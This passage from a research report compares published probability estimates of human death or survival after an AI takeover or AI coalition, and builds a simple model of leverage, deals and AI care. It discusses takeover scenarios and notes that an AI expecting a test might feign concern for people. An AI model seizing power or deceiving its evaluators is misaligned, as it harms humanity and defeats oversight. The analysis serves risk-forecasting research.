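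### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give a much more detailed estimate. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and considers three ways people could die: from the AIs' industrial expansion, because the AIs want to kill them, or from the takeover itself.

For industrial expansion, he puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%. The motive could be their own concern or payment from someone else. He puts the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%, for reasons such as impatience or a race among AIs. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

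He then makes two small adjustments in people's favor. First, he gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, so the result becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Second, the AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all.

After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. The 15% is a judgment and doesn't follow from the earlier steps. In expectation, industry kills about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, and less complete disasters for the rest.

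An AI might also come to want people dead or drastically changed, because people feature heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and gives it a 4% chance of causing extinction. He puts the chance that the takeover itself kills everyone at 5%, assuming industry doesn't.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. If they were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. He isn't predicting that half of humanity will die, because this figure averages very different outcomes.

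He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human dies as a result within 300 years, and people who agree to live on as uploads don't count as dead. A takeover that left a thousand survivors in a shelter would therefore fall within the 75%.

The estimate also groups together coalitions, single AIs, and AIs that can't cooperate. The 20% should be lower for a coalition whose members keep their deals, because they could avoid a race, but having several rogue AIs could make mass deaths during the takeover more likely. Greenblatt gives no separate figures, so it's unclear whether the estimate would be higher or lower for a coalition.

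He doubts that the exact number should affect what people do. Even if the chance of extinction after a takeover were 90% instead of 10%, people would have similar reasons to prevent the takeover, because they would lose control of the future either way.

### Why Levin expects more deaths

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a more divided forecast. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures aren't conditional on a takeover. If one happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

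Levin doesn't explain how he got 89%, but his other numbers produce it if every takeover kills at least 1% of people and the 8% of cases in the middle kill half of humanity on average. Expected deaths are then 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5, or 33% of humanity. Dividing by the 37% of cases that kill at least 1% of people gives 89%.

If this is what he did, he left out takeovers in which almost nobody dies. Moving 29 of his 63 percentage points into that category would make expected deaths 0.33 ÷ 0.66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's estimate. Much of their apparent disagreement could therefore be about how many takeovers kill almost nobody, or about what counts as a takeover.

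Levin gives several reasons why an AI would be unlikely to kill about half of humanity. One is that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. This makes sense if people can still fight, but in Greenblatt's calculation the AIs already hold effectively all power by the time industry boils the oceans, so they might be able to ignore any resistance.

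He also argues that defenses tend to work until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, for example, but deaths can jump once the hospitals are full. He loosely compares this to airliner accidents. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill only a third or a half. But unlike a crash, an AI might kill only the people who threatened it.

Levin's last reason is that an AI might not act rationally. He says that when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating or malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if this made its own plans less likely to succeed, and it wouldn't hold back because of a calculation about lost galaxies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to fit this description.

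### Christiano's older figures

Paul Christiano published a longer list of probabilities in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AIs that people build and 7% for smarter AIs that those AIs build later. He put the chance that most people die because of a takeover at 11%, which implies that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing most people.

The list also covers disasters without a takeover. Christiano gave a 9% chance that most people die from something else during a period of rapid change, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity permanently damages its future in some other way. Adding the 22% for takeover gives a 46% chance of an irreversible mistake within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He warned that his numbers change from day to day and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% for the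 same event.

Al-Sibai's news report *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes Christiano giving a 10 to 20% chance on a podcast of "AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead." This is the chance of takeover and deaths together, so it corresponds to the 11% in his list, not the 22%. Christiano said he wrote the list largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast.

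A commenter replied with a similar estimate. They gave a 40% chance that AIs become able to take over before people solve alignment. They then allowed 10% for catastrophic misuse of AI and 33% for events that fit none of their categories, which left a 24% chance of a takeover (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.67). In about half of these takeovers, they expected many people to live "pretty reasonable lives". This is one of the few published estimates of how people would live after a takeover, although "many" could leave out billions.

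### More pessimistic estimates

The economist James Miller estimated in 2023 that humanity had a 10 to 40% chance of survival. He didn't derive the range from smaller probabilities, but his reasoning is closer to coalition theory than Greenblatt's is. He thinks people's best hope is that misaligned AIs find it useful to preserve them. Like Hanson, he thinks AIs might respect human property to keep their own safe, and he adds that market prices would give all the AIs useful information.

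AIs that can read each other's code might form an alliance that excludes people. Miller therefore suggests that people who can't build AIs they understand might try to build AIs that other AIs can't understand either. A reader replied that people probably couldn't do that either. If the reader is right, Miller's idea does little to raise the odds that humans would be in the winning coalition.

He also calculated a minimum chance of survival based on the possibility that aliens would intervene. He gave a pessimistic 10% chance that aliens are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop a murderous AI, and a 50% chance that they would stop it without wiping out humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.5%. Each input is a guess, so the result is no more reliable than the 10 to 40% estimate.

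In 2026, another commenter put the chance of avoiding doom at about one in six if someone builds superintelligence. Nearly all of that chance was for a future with "humans as house pets". The commenter thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible, and that people would have about as much control over the relationship as dogs have over theirs with people. This future would meet the survival grade and perhaps provide comfort, but people would have no say in it.

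Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone unless the world bans it. Soares's discussion with Christiano shows that this prediction still allows for brain scans in storage or for people whom an AI keeps and changes. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (December 2025) expresses the belief that Yudkowsky and Soares both gave a decent chance to some small or frozen remnant surviving because of acausal trade, but says that a search for where they had said so was unsuccessful.

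### Polls and other starting points

The polls asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum about outcomes ranging from mass suffering to greater wealth for everyone. In one scenario, an AI keeps about a thousand people alive on a space station forever. In another, an AI freezes people while its expansion overheats the Earth, then thaws them once the planet recovers. One critic objected that such outcomes are unstable because anyone who is powerless, useless and in the way ends up dead.

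The median estimates were a 15% chance of mass loss of life if AI reaches human-level general ability, and a 15% chance of losing power without mass loss of life. Only 12 people answered the question about deaths, and between 5 and 7 answered each of the last three questions. About 80% of the 21 people who answered a separate question didn't consider disempowerment to be doom. One respondent gave catastrophe 15% and disempowerment 60%, so their probability of doom depended almost entirely on whether they counted a peaceful loss of control as doom.

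A trader also surveyed 21 people at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, to settle a Manifold question. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 18.7%, but the median was 10%, so a few high answers must have pulled up the average.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected many kinds of comparison to try to find a base rate, from invasive mammals that wiped out island birds to recalls of faulty cars. For dangerous inventions, he started from a standard statistical assumption: after n inventions without a disaster, the chance that the next one causes a disaster is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). If seven such inventions had not destroyed humanity, the eighth would have about a 6% chance of doing so.

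His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the comparisons. He also estimated that superhuman AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people have now. These percentages are shares of resources, not probabilities of an AI takeover.

Formal models mostly show what human survival depends on, without giving a probability. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AIs that share technology and can therefore all fail together. If people mainly restore the AIs that helped them, natural selection can favor helpful AIs. It does not favor them if people are bad at telling which AIs helped, or if the AIs can mostly restore themselves. Even when some helpfulness persists, it may be too little for people to survive. Estimating a probability of survival from this model would require probabilities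 for how well people can tell which AIs helped and how far AIs can restore themselves.

### Which numbers are comparable

The table lists what each number measures and what it assumes. The last column shows the grade of inclusion that the event bears on.

| Source | Event | Assumes | Number | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025 | Everyone dies within 300 years | AI takeover | About 25% | Survival |
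| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025 | Expected share of people who die | AI takeover | About 50% | Survival |
| Levin, 2026 | Extinction or a captive remnant | No takeover assumed | 29% | Survival |
| Levin, 2026 | Expected share of people who die | AI takeover | About 89% | Survival |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Nothing further | 22% | A say |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die because of a takeover | Nothing further | 11% | Survival |
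| Christiano, quoted by Al-Sibai | Takeover with many or most people dead | Nothing further | 10–20% | Survival |
| Commenter, 2023 | Many people live reasonable lives | AI takeover | About 50% | Survival, perhaps a share |
| Miller, 2023 | Humanity survives | No takeover assumed | 10–40% | Survival |
| Commenter, 2026 | No doom, mostly life as pets | Someone builds superintelligence | About 17% | Survival without a say |
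| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Superintelligence without a ban | Near certain | Survival |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 2025 | Mass loss of life | Human-level AI | Median 15% | Survival |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 2025 | Loss of power without mass deaths | Human-level AI | Median 15% | A say |
| Manifold survey, 2025 | AI causes extinction | Nothing further | Mean 18.7%, median 10% | Survival |
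| Freitas-Groff, 2023 | Extinction by 2070 | Superhuman AI | 0.01–17% | Survival |
| Freitas-Groff, 2023 | Share of current human resources AI controls | Superhuman AI | 5–60% | A share |
| Manifold market | Balance among AIs that includes people | An okay outcome | 1.5% | A share |

Greenblatt, Levin and Christiano each give or imply a figure for deaths after a takeover, so their estimates are the easiest to compare. Christiano's implied 50% is the chance that most people die, but he said this was fairly close to the fraction of people he expected to die. His agreement with Greenblatt is only weak confirmation, because both rely heavily on the idea that AIs might care slightly about people.

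Multiplying Christiano's 22% chance of takeover by Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover leads to extinction gives a 5.5% overall chance of extinction through takeover. This is about half the median from the conference survey, but respondents were estimating extinction from any AI-related cause, and some may have thought a takeover much more likely than Christiano did.

Greenblatt and Miller do seem to disagree, though only Greenblatt assumes a takeover. Even if a takeover were certain, Greenblatt would give a 75% chance that somebody survived, while Miller's highest figure is 40%. They could both be right only if other dangers were very large, or if Miller counted humanity as surviving only when much more than a remnant was left.

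The two medians of 15% in the forum polls don't show that half of all takeovers would be bloodless, because different numbers of people answered the two questions and AI could cause mass deaths without taking over. One person's answers to both questions would be more informative than the two medians.

None of these numbers is an estimate of the chance that a coalition of AIs would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. The commenter's estimate for "reasonable lives" comes closest for a world after a takeover, but it depends on what counts as reasonable.

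## How to build an estimate, and why the result moves so much

Any estimate of the probability that a coalition of AIs would include people has to combine several inputs. The estimate below is this report's own illustration and uses invented inputs, so the totals matter less than how much they change when an input changes.

Suppose we want to estimate the probability that the human population will still be at least half its present size a century after several AI systems form a winning coalition. This is the survival grade of inclusion, with a specific population threshold and date. The estimate assumes that a coalition forms, so it leaves out futures with a single dominant AI and futures in which no AI becomes that powerful. It doesn't assume that every member of the coalition is misaligned.

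### Three inputs

People could survive because they have leverage or because the AIs care about them. Three numbers describe these routes:

- p is the chance that people have leverage when the coalition forms.
- k is the chance that, if they have leverage, a deal includes them and holds for the whole century.
- c is the chance that care for people is enough if there is no such deal.

A lasting deal protects people with probability pk. In the other 1 − pk of cases they need the AIs to care, so the total chance of survival is

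pk + (1 − pk)c.

An optimist might expect the coalition to form while AIs still depend on people to run chip factories and power stations, and choose 0.5 for p and 0.6 for k. They might also choose 0.7 for c, close to Greenblatt's 68% chance that AIs have a sufficient motive to spare people from industrial expansion. A lasting deal then has a 30% chance. Care adds 0.7 of the remaining 70%, or 49 percentage points, for a total of 79%.

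A pessimist might expect that AIs will run the factories themselves by then and that evenly matched AIs would expel people, as in coalition theory. With p at 0.05, k at 0.2 and c at 0.02, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%.

Most of this gap comes from c. If the pessimist accepted only the optimist's c, the total would rise from 3% to 70%. Accepting the optimist's p and k instead would raise it only to 31%. This is because the deal needs two things to go right, while care can still work whenever the deal fails.

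Leverage matters more if the coalition forms early. With p and k both at 0.9, people would have an 81% chance of a lasting deal, and raising c from 0.02 to 0.7 would raise the total only from 81% to 94%. So two people who seem to disagree about AI values may actually disagree about when the coalition will form.

It is easy to overestimate c, because it applies only to cases where no deal protected people, and those cases are probably worse than average. Suppose coalitions come in two equally likely kinds, and p is 0.5 for both. One kind keeps its deals 90% of the time and has a 90% chance of caring enough. For the other kind, the figures are 30% and 10%. The averages are 0.6 for k and 0.5 for c, which give a total of 65%. But averaging the separate totals for each kind gives 59%. Most cases where no deal protected people involve the second kind of coalition, so the right value for c is about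 0.41.

The value of k depends heavily on how long a deal has to last. A deal with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Assuming a constant yearly risk may be too pessimistic, since a deal that survives the first few decades could become harder to break.

Changing the grade of inclusion also changes the inputs. Suppose only a third of the optimist's lasting deals give people a say in decisions, and when no deal does, the AIs' care for people gives them a say 5% of the time. The chance of a say is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. The same person could report a 79% chance of survival and a 14.5% chance of a say without contradiction.

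### How many AIs have to care

The value of c depends on how many members of the coalition must care about people, which a single number doesn't show. Suppose a coalition has five AIs, each with a 30% chance of caring enough. If their values are independent, the chance that people are included is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, when one caring AI is sufficient, and 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, when all five must care. If the AIs have identical values, they all care or none does, so the chance is 30% under either rule.

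The table adds a rule that a majority must care, and an intermediate case in which the AIs' values are equally likely to be identical or independent.

| How the AIs' values are related | One is enough | Three of five must care | All five must care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 16% | 0.24% |
| Even chance of identical or independent | 57% | 23% | 15% |
| Identical | 30% | 30% | 30% |

One AI that cares about people could be enough for human survival if coalition members keep their deals, because it could offer the others something in return for sparing people. But all of them might have to care if any one could release a deadly virus that the rest couldn't stop. The number that must care may also depend on whether inclusion means survival or prosperity. Mohseni's result, that a single insufficiently aligned AI eventually reduces people's share, is about whether people stay as well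 off as they were before AI, which is harder to achieve than survival. One caring AI might therefore be enough to keep people alive but not to keep them prosperous.

With twenty independent AIs instead of five, the chance that at least one would care about people is 99.9%, but the chance that all of them would is less than one in ten billion. Whether more AIs would make people safer therefore depends almost entirely on how many of them need to care.

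The AIs are also hard to count, because all of one developer's AIs may bargain as a single party, as Mohseni notes. If the five AIs come from two developers and each developer's AIs share the same values, there are only two independent chances that an AI cares. The probability that at least one cares falls from 83% to 51%, while the probability that all care rises from 0.24% to 9%.

AIs that never communicate and come from different companies can still have correlated values, because everyone might be wrong about the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training AIs to care is fairly easy, in which case each AI has a 55% chance of caring, and a 50% chance that it hardly ever works, in which case each has a 5% chance. The average is still 30%. But the chance that at least one of five cares is now 60%, even if the AIs are otherwise independent, and the chance that all five care is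 2.5%, ten times as high as before. Someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is should therefore not treat the five AIs as independent.

### How AIs value resources

An AI coalition can give some weight to human interests and still leave people with nothing. Suppose the AIs merge into a successor that maximizes a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.001 on human interests and 0.999 on everything else. People get a share x of all resources. If all these values are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, the successor maximizes

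0.001 ln x + 0.999 ln(1 − x).

It gives people more until another small amount would add only as much to the first term as it takes from the second. That happens when 0.001/x = 0.999/(1 − x), so x, people's share of all resources, is 0.001, or 0.1%.

If all the values are linear, the sum is 0.001x + 0.999(1 − x). Each unit that goes to people adds 0.001 and takes away 0.999, so the successor gives them none.

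Between these cases, value could grow with resources raised to some power a between 0 and 1. People's share divided by everyone else's is then (0.001/0.999) raised to the power 1/(1 − a). The weight on human interests is the same in every row of this table:

| How value grows with resources | People's share |
|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.1% |
| Square root (a = 1/2) | About a millionth |
| a = 2/3 | About a billionth |
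| a = 3/4 | About a trillionth |
| Linear | Nothing |

If *a* is 1/2, people get about a millionth of all resources. Greenblatt roughly guesses that a thousandth of that share, or a billionth of all resources, would be enough to leave the Earth intact. If *a* is 3/4, people get about a trillionth, which is roughly what he guesses it would take to keep them as uploads. Nobody knows how to measure *a* for an AI, or whether one number could describe its values.

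The logarithm gives a hopeful result partly because ln x falls without limit as x approaches 0. Under the formula, leaving people with nothing is therefore infinitely bad, so a successor that gave any weight at all to human interests would avoid it. An AI that only slightly preferred a world with people in it wouldn't necessarily consider that outcome infinitely bad.

The two sides could also value resources differently. If human interests are logarithmic in resources and the AIs' goals are linear, people still get about 0.1% when having all the resources would be worth 1 to the AIs' goals. But if greater capability makes every unit a thousand times as valuable to those goals, people's share falls to about a millionth. The same effect makes the required alignment rise with capability in Mohseni's model when goals are insatiable.

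AIs with linear goals might draw lots for the universe instead of maximizing a weighted sum. A party that represented people and had a weight of 0.001 would then have one chance in a thousand of winning everything. People's average share would be 0.1%, the same as in the logarithmic case, but they would almost certainly get nothing instead of almost certainly surviving.

### Adding routes and multiplying steps

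We can rewrite the three-input formula as 1 − (1 − pk)(1 − c), because people lose only if the deal fails and care fails too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use this structure to estimate whether humanity survives AI at all. They describe four stories in which it does:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
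- Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AIs that would destroy it.

Each story is a layer of protection, and humanity needs only one to work. The method is to estimate the chance that each layer fails if the earlier ones have failed, and then multiply the four chances. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity is destroyed only if every coin lands tails. They work out the result for several imaginary people:

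| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but their estimates of the chance of survival differ much less, at 34% and 99.99%. Multiplying probabilities makes disagreements look enormous when the product is small, so it helps to report the chances of both destruction and survival.

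"Destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world where AIs govern but leave people largely free in their private lives. These numbers fall between the "survival" and "a say" grades, so we can't compare them directly with the 3% and 79% above.

Cappelen and colleagues prefer to start with survival because this makes optimists explain how humanity would survive, instead of only criticizing stories about disaster. Suppose an optimist is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will save people. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, the optimist must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable because each survival story has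 serious problems. For example, researchers keep making AI more capable, and a ban needs the agreement of countries that are competing with each other.

An AI coalition matters only if both plateaus have failed. *AI Survival Stories* briefly considers misaligned AIs that can't destroy humanity because they are locked in a stable conflict with each other. It treats this as an extreme case of oversight and expects the same weakness, which is that safety and danger would rise and fall at different rates, so the balance would probably fail at some point over thousands of years. A deal that includes people is a different route to survival, because the AIs would have stopped fighting.

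Adding another way for humans to survive raises a pessimist's estimate far more than an optimist's. For instance, the three-input formula leaves out compensation from aliens or distant civilizations. If that had a 10% chance of saving people when leverage and care had both failed, the optimist's total would rise from 79% to 81%, and the pessimist's from 3% to 13%.

This makes it easy to inflate the total by adding routes. Five extra routes with a 10% chance each would raise the pessimist's 3% to 43%, although 10% sounds modest for each. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about arguments that an event is likely because it could happen in many ways. Slightly overestimating the probability of each one can push the total far too high, often without anyone writing down the numbers.

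Multiplying steps can cause the opposite error. The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in a 2021 report by multiplying the chances of six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), he compared his numbers with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests:

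| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of AI is possible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building something attractive but misaligned | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
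| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | About 5% | About 0.2% |

The superforecasters directly estimated a 1% chance that all the premises were true, about five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. The gap could arise even if every forecaster reasoned well, because each number is a median and the medians may come from different people. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if AI reaches human-level general ability by 2070. That estimate has a later date and a different condition, so it can't be used to decide which of the other two numbers is better.

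The sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, is largely a question about values. The superforecasters gave it 40%. Someone who thinks a good future requires people to have a say in it would put it near 100%, which would raise the overall estimate from 0.2% to about 0.5% without changing any prediction about AI.

Multiplying is correct if every input is right, but people tend to underestimate the later steps because they don't fully imagine having been wrong about the earlier ones. Suppose two views of AI are equally plausible. On one, each of six steps toward disaster has a 90% chance, and on the other each has a 30% chance. Using the average of 60% for every step gives 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Working out each view separately and then averaging gives 27%. If the first five steps have already happened, the first view is almost certainly right, so the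 sixth step should have about a 90% chance.

People also dislike giving extreme probabilities. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, while ten steps at 95% multiply to 60%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% will get a low estimate from any long list of steps, whatever the subject.

Carlsmith takes the criticism seriously but still thinks we should break claims into parts. In a reply on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argues that treating a claim as a single block can hide how many conditions it depends on. As a partial check, he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. This seems a sensible compromise, because if a three-step and a six-step version give very different answers, at least one contains a mistake.

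The direction of the error depends on which probabilities we multiply. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of steps toward disaster, and Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities that protections fail. In both cases, underestimating the later probabilities would make disaster look too unlikely. Someone who instead multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go right for an AI to care about people will tend to make survival look too unlikely.

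People also disagree about whether catastrophe or avoiding it requires many conditions to hold. The forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's six conditions, which must all hold for a catastrophe, with Nate Soares's view that any of several conditions could cause one. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related complaint that asking how people avoid catastrophe may produce lower estimates of risk than asking how they reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely.

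Whether an estimate requires every condition to hold or only one can matter more than the probabilities put into it. If human survival needs five independent conditions that each have an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 33%. If it needs only one of five independent safeguards that each have a 20% chance, the chance is 67%. An estimate for a coalition of AIs involves both structures, because either leverage or the AIs' care for humans could get humans included, but a lasting deal needs leverage, an agreement and a way to enforce it.

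### Making and reporting an estimate

These problems suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to make an estimate of their own:

1. Fix the event. Write down the grade of inclusion, which people count, the date, and whether the estimate assumes a coalition or an AI takeover.
2. Estimate each route on the assumption that the routes before it have failed. Then guess the total directly, without the formula, and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.
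3. Look for common causes that would move several inputs together, such as how hard alignment is. Make a separate estimate for each possibility and average the totals, not the inputs.
4. Report a range, using sets of inputs that one person could believe together.
5. Change one input at a time to see which ones matter.
6. For each input, name an observation that would change it.

For example, middle values of 0.25 for p, 0.4 for k and 0.3 for c give a 37% chance of survival. The table changes one input at a time to the pessimist's and the optimist's value, keeping the other two at their middle values.

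| Input | Pessimist's value | Optimist's value | Observation that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, people have leverage | 31% | 44% | AIs build and power new data centers with almost no human work |
| k, a deal includes people and holds | 34% | 41% | AIs can verify each other's promises, but people can't verify theirs |
| c, care is enough otherwise | 12% | 73% | AIs' concern for people fades as training makes them more capable |

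Changing c moves the answer by 61 percentage points, compared with 13 for p and 7 for k. Further research on this version of the question should therefore focus mostly on AI values, including how many AIs must care and how they value resources, since c depends on both.

For p, Mohseni recommends monitoring how capable AI systems are and how much of the labor, chips and power they need still depends on people. Anyone can measure these without knowing what an AI wants. Evidence about c is harder to get, because an AI that expects a test might pretend to care. Stronger evidence would be an AI giving up something it wanted in order to protect people when it had no reason to think anyone would find out. Researchers would also have to test models from several companies, because the correlation between the models' values matters as much as the average.

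The range needs as much care as the middle value, because the chance of an extreme result depends on whether the inputs move together. The pessimist's 3% uses the lowest value for all three inputs. If each input had a 10% chance of being that low, all three would be that low one time in a thousand if they were independent, but one time in ten if a single cause drove them all. Fast progress in robotics could lower both p and k, since it would reduce people's leverage and the AIs' reasons to keep a deal.

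Someone who considers the optimist and the pessimist equally credible should report an average of 41%, along with the 3% and 79% behind it. Because those two estimates are so far apart, the average should move quickly when evidence favors one of them. If researchers observed something three times as likely on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's, the pessimist's view would get 75% of the weight and the estimate would fall to 22%.
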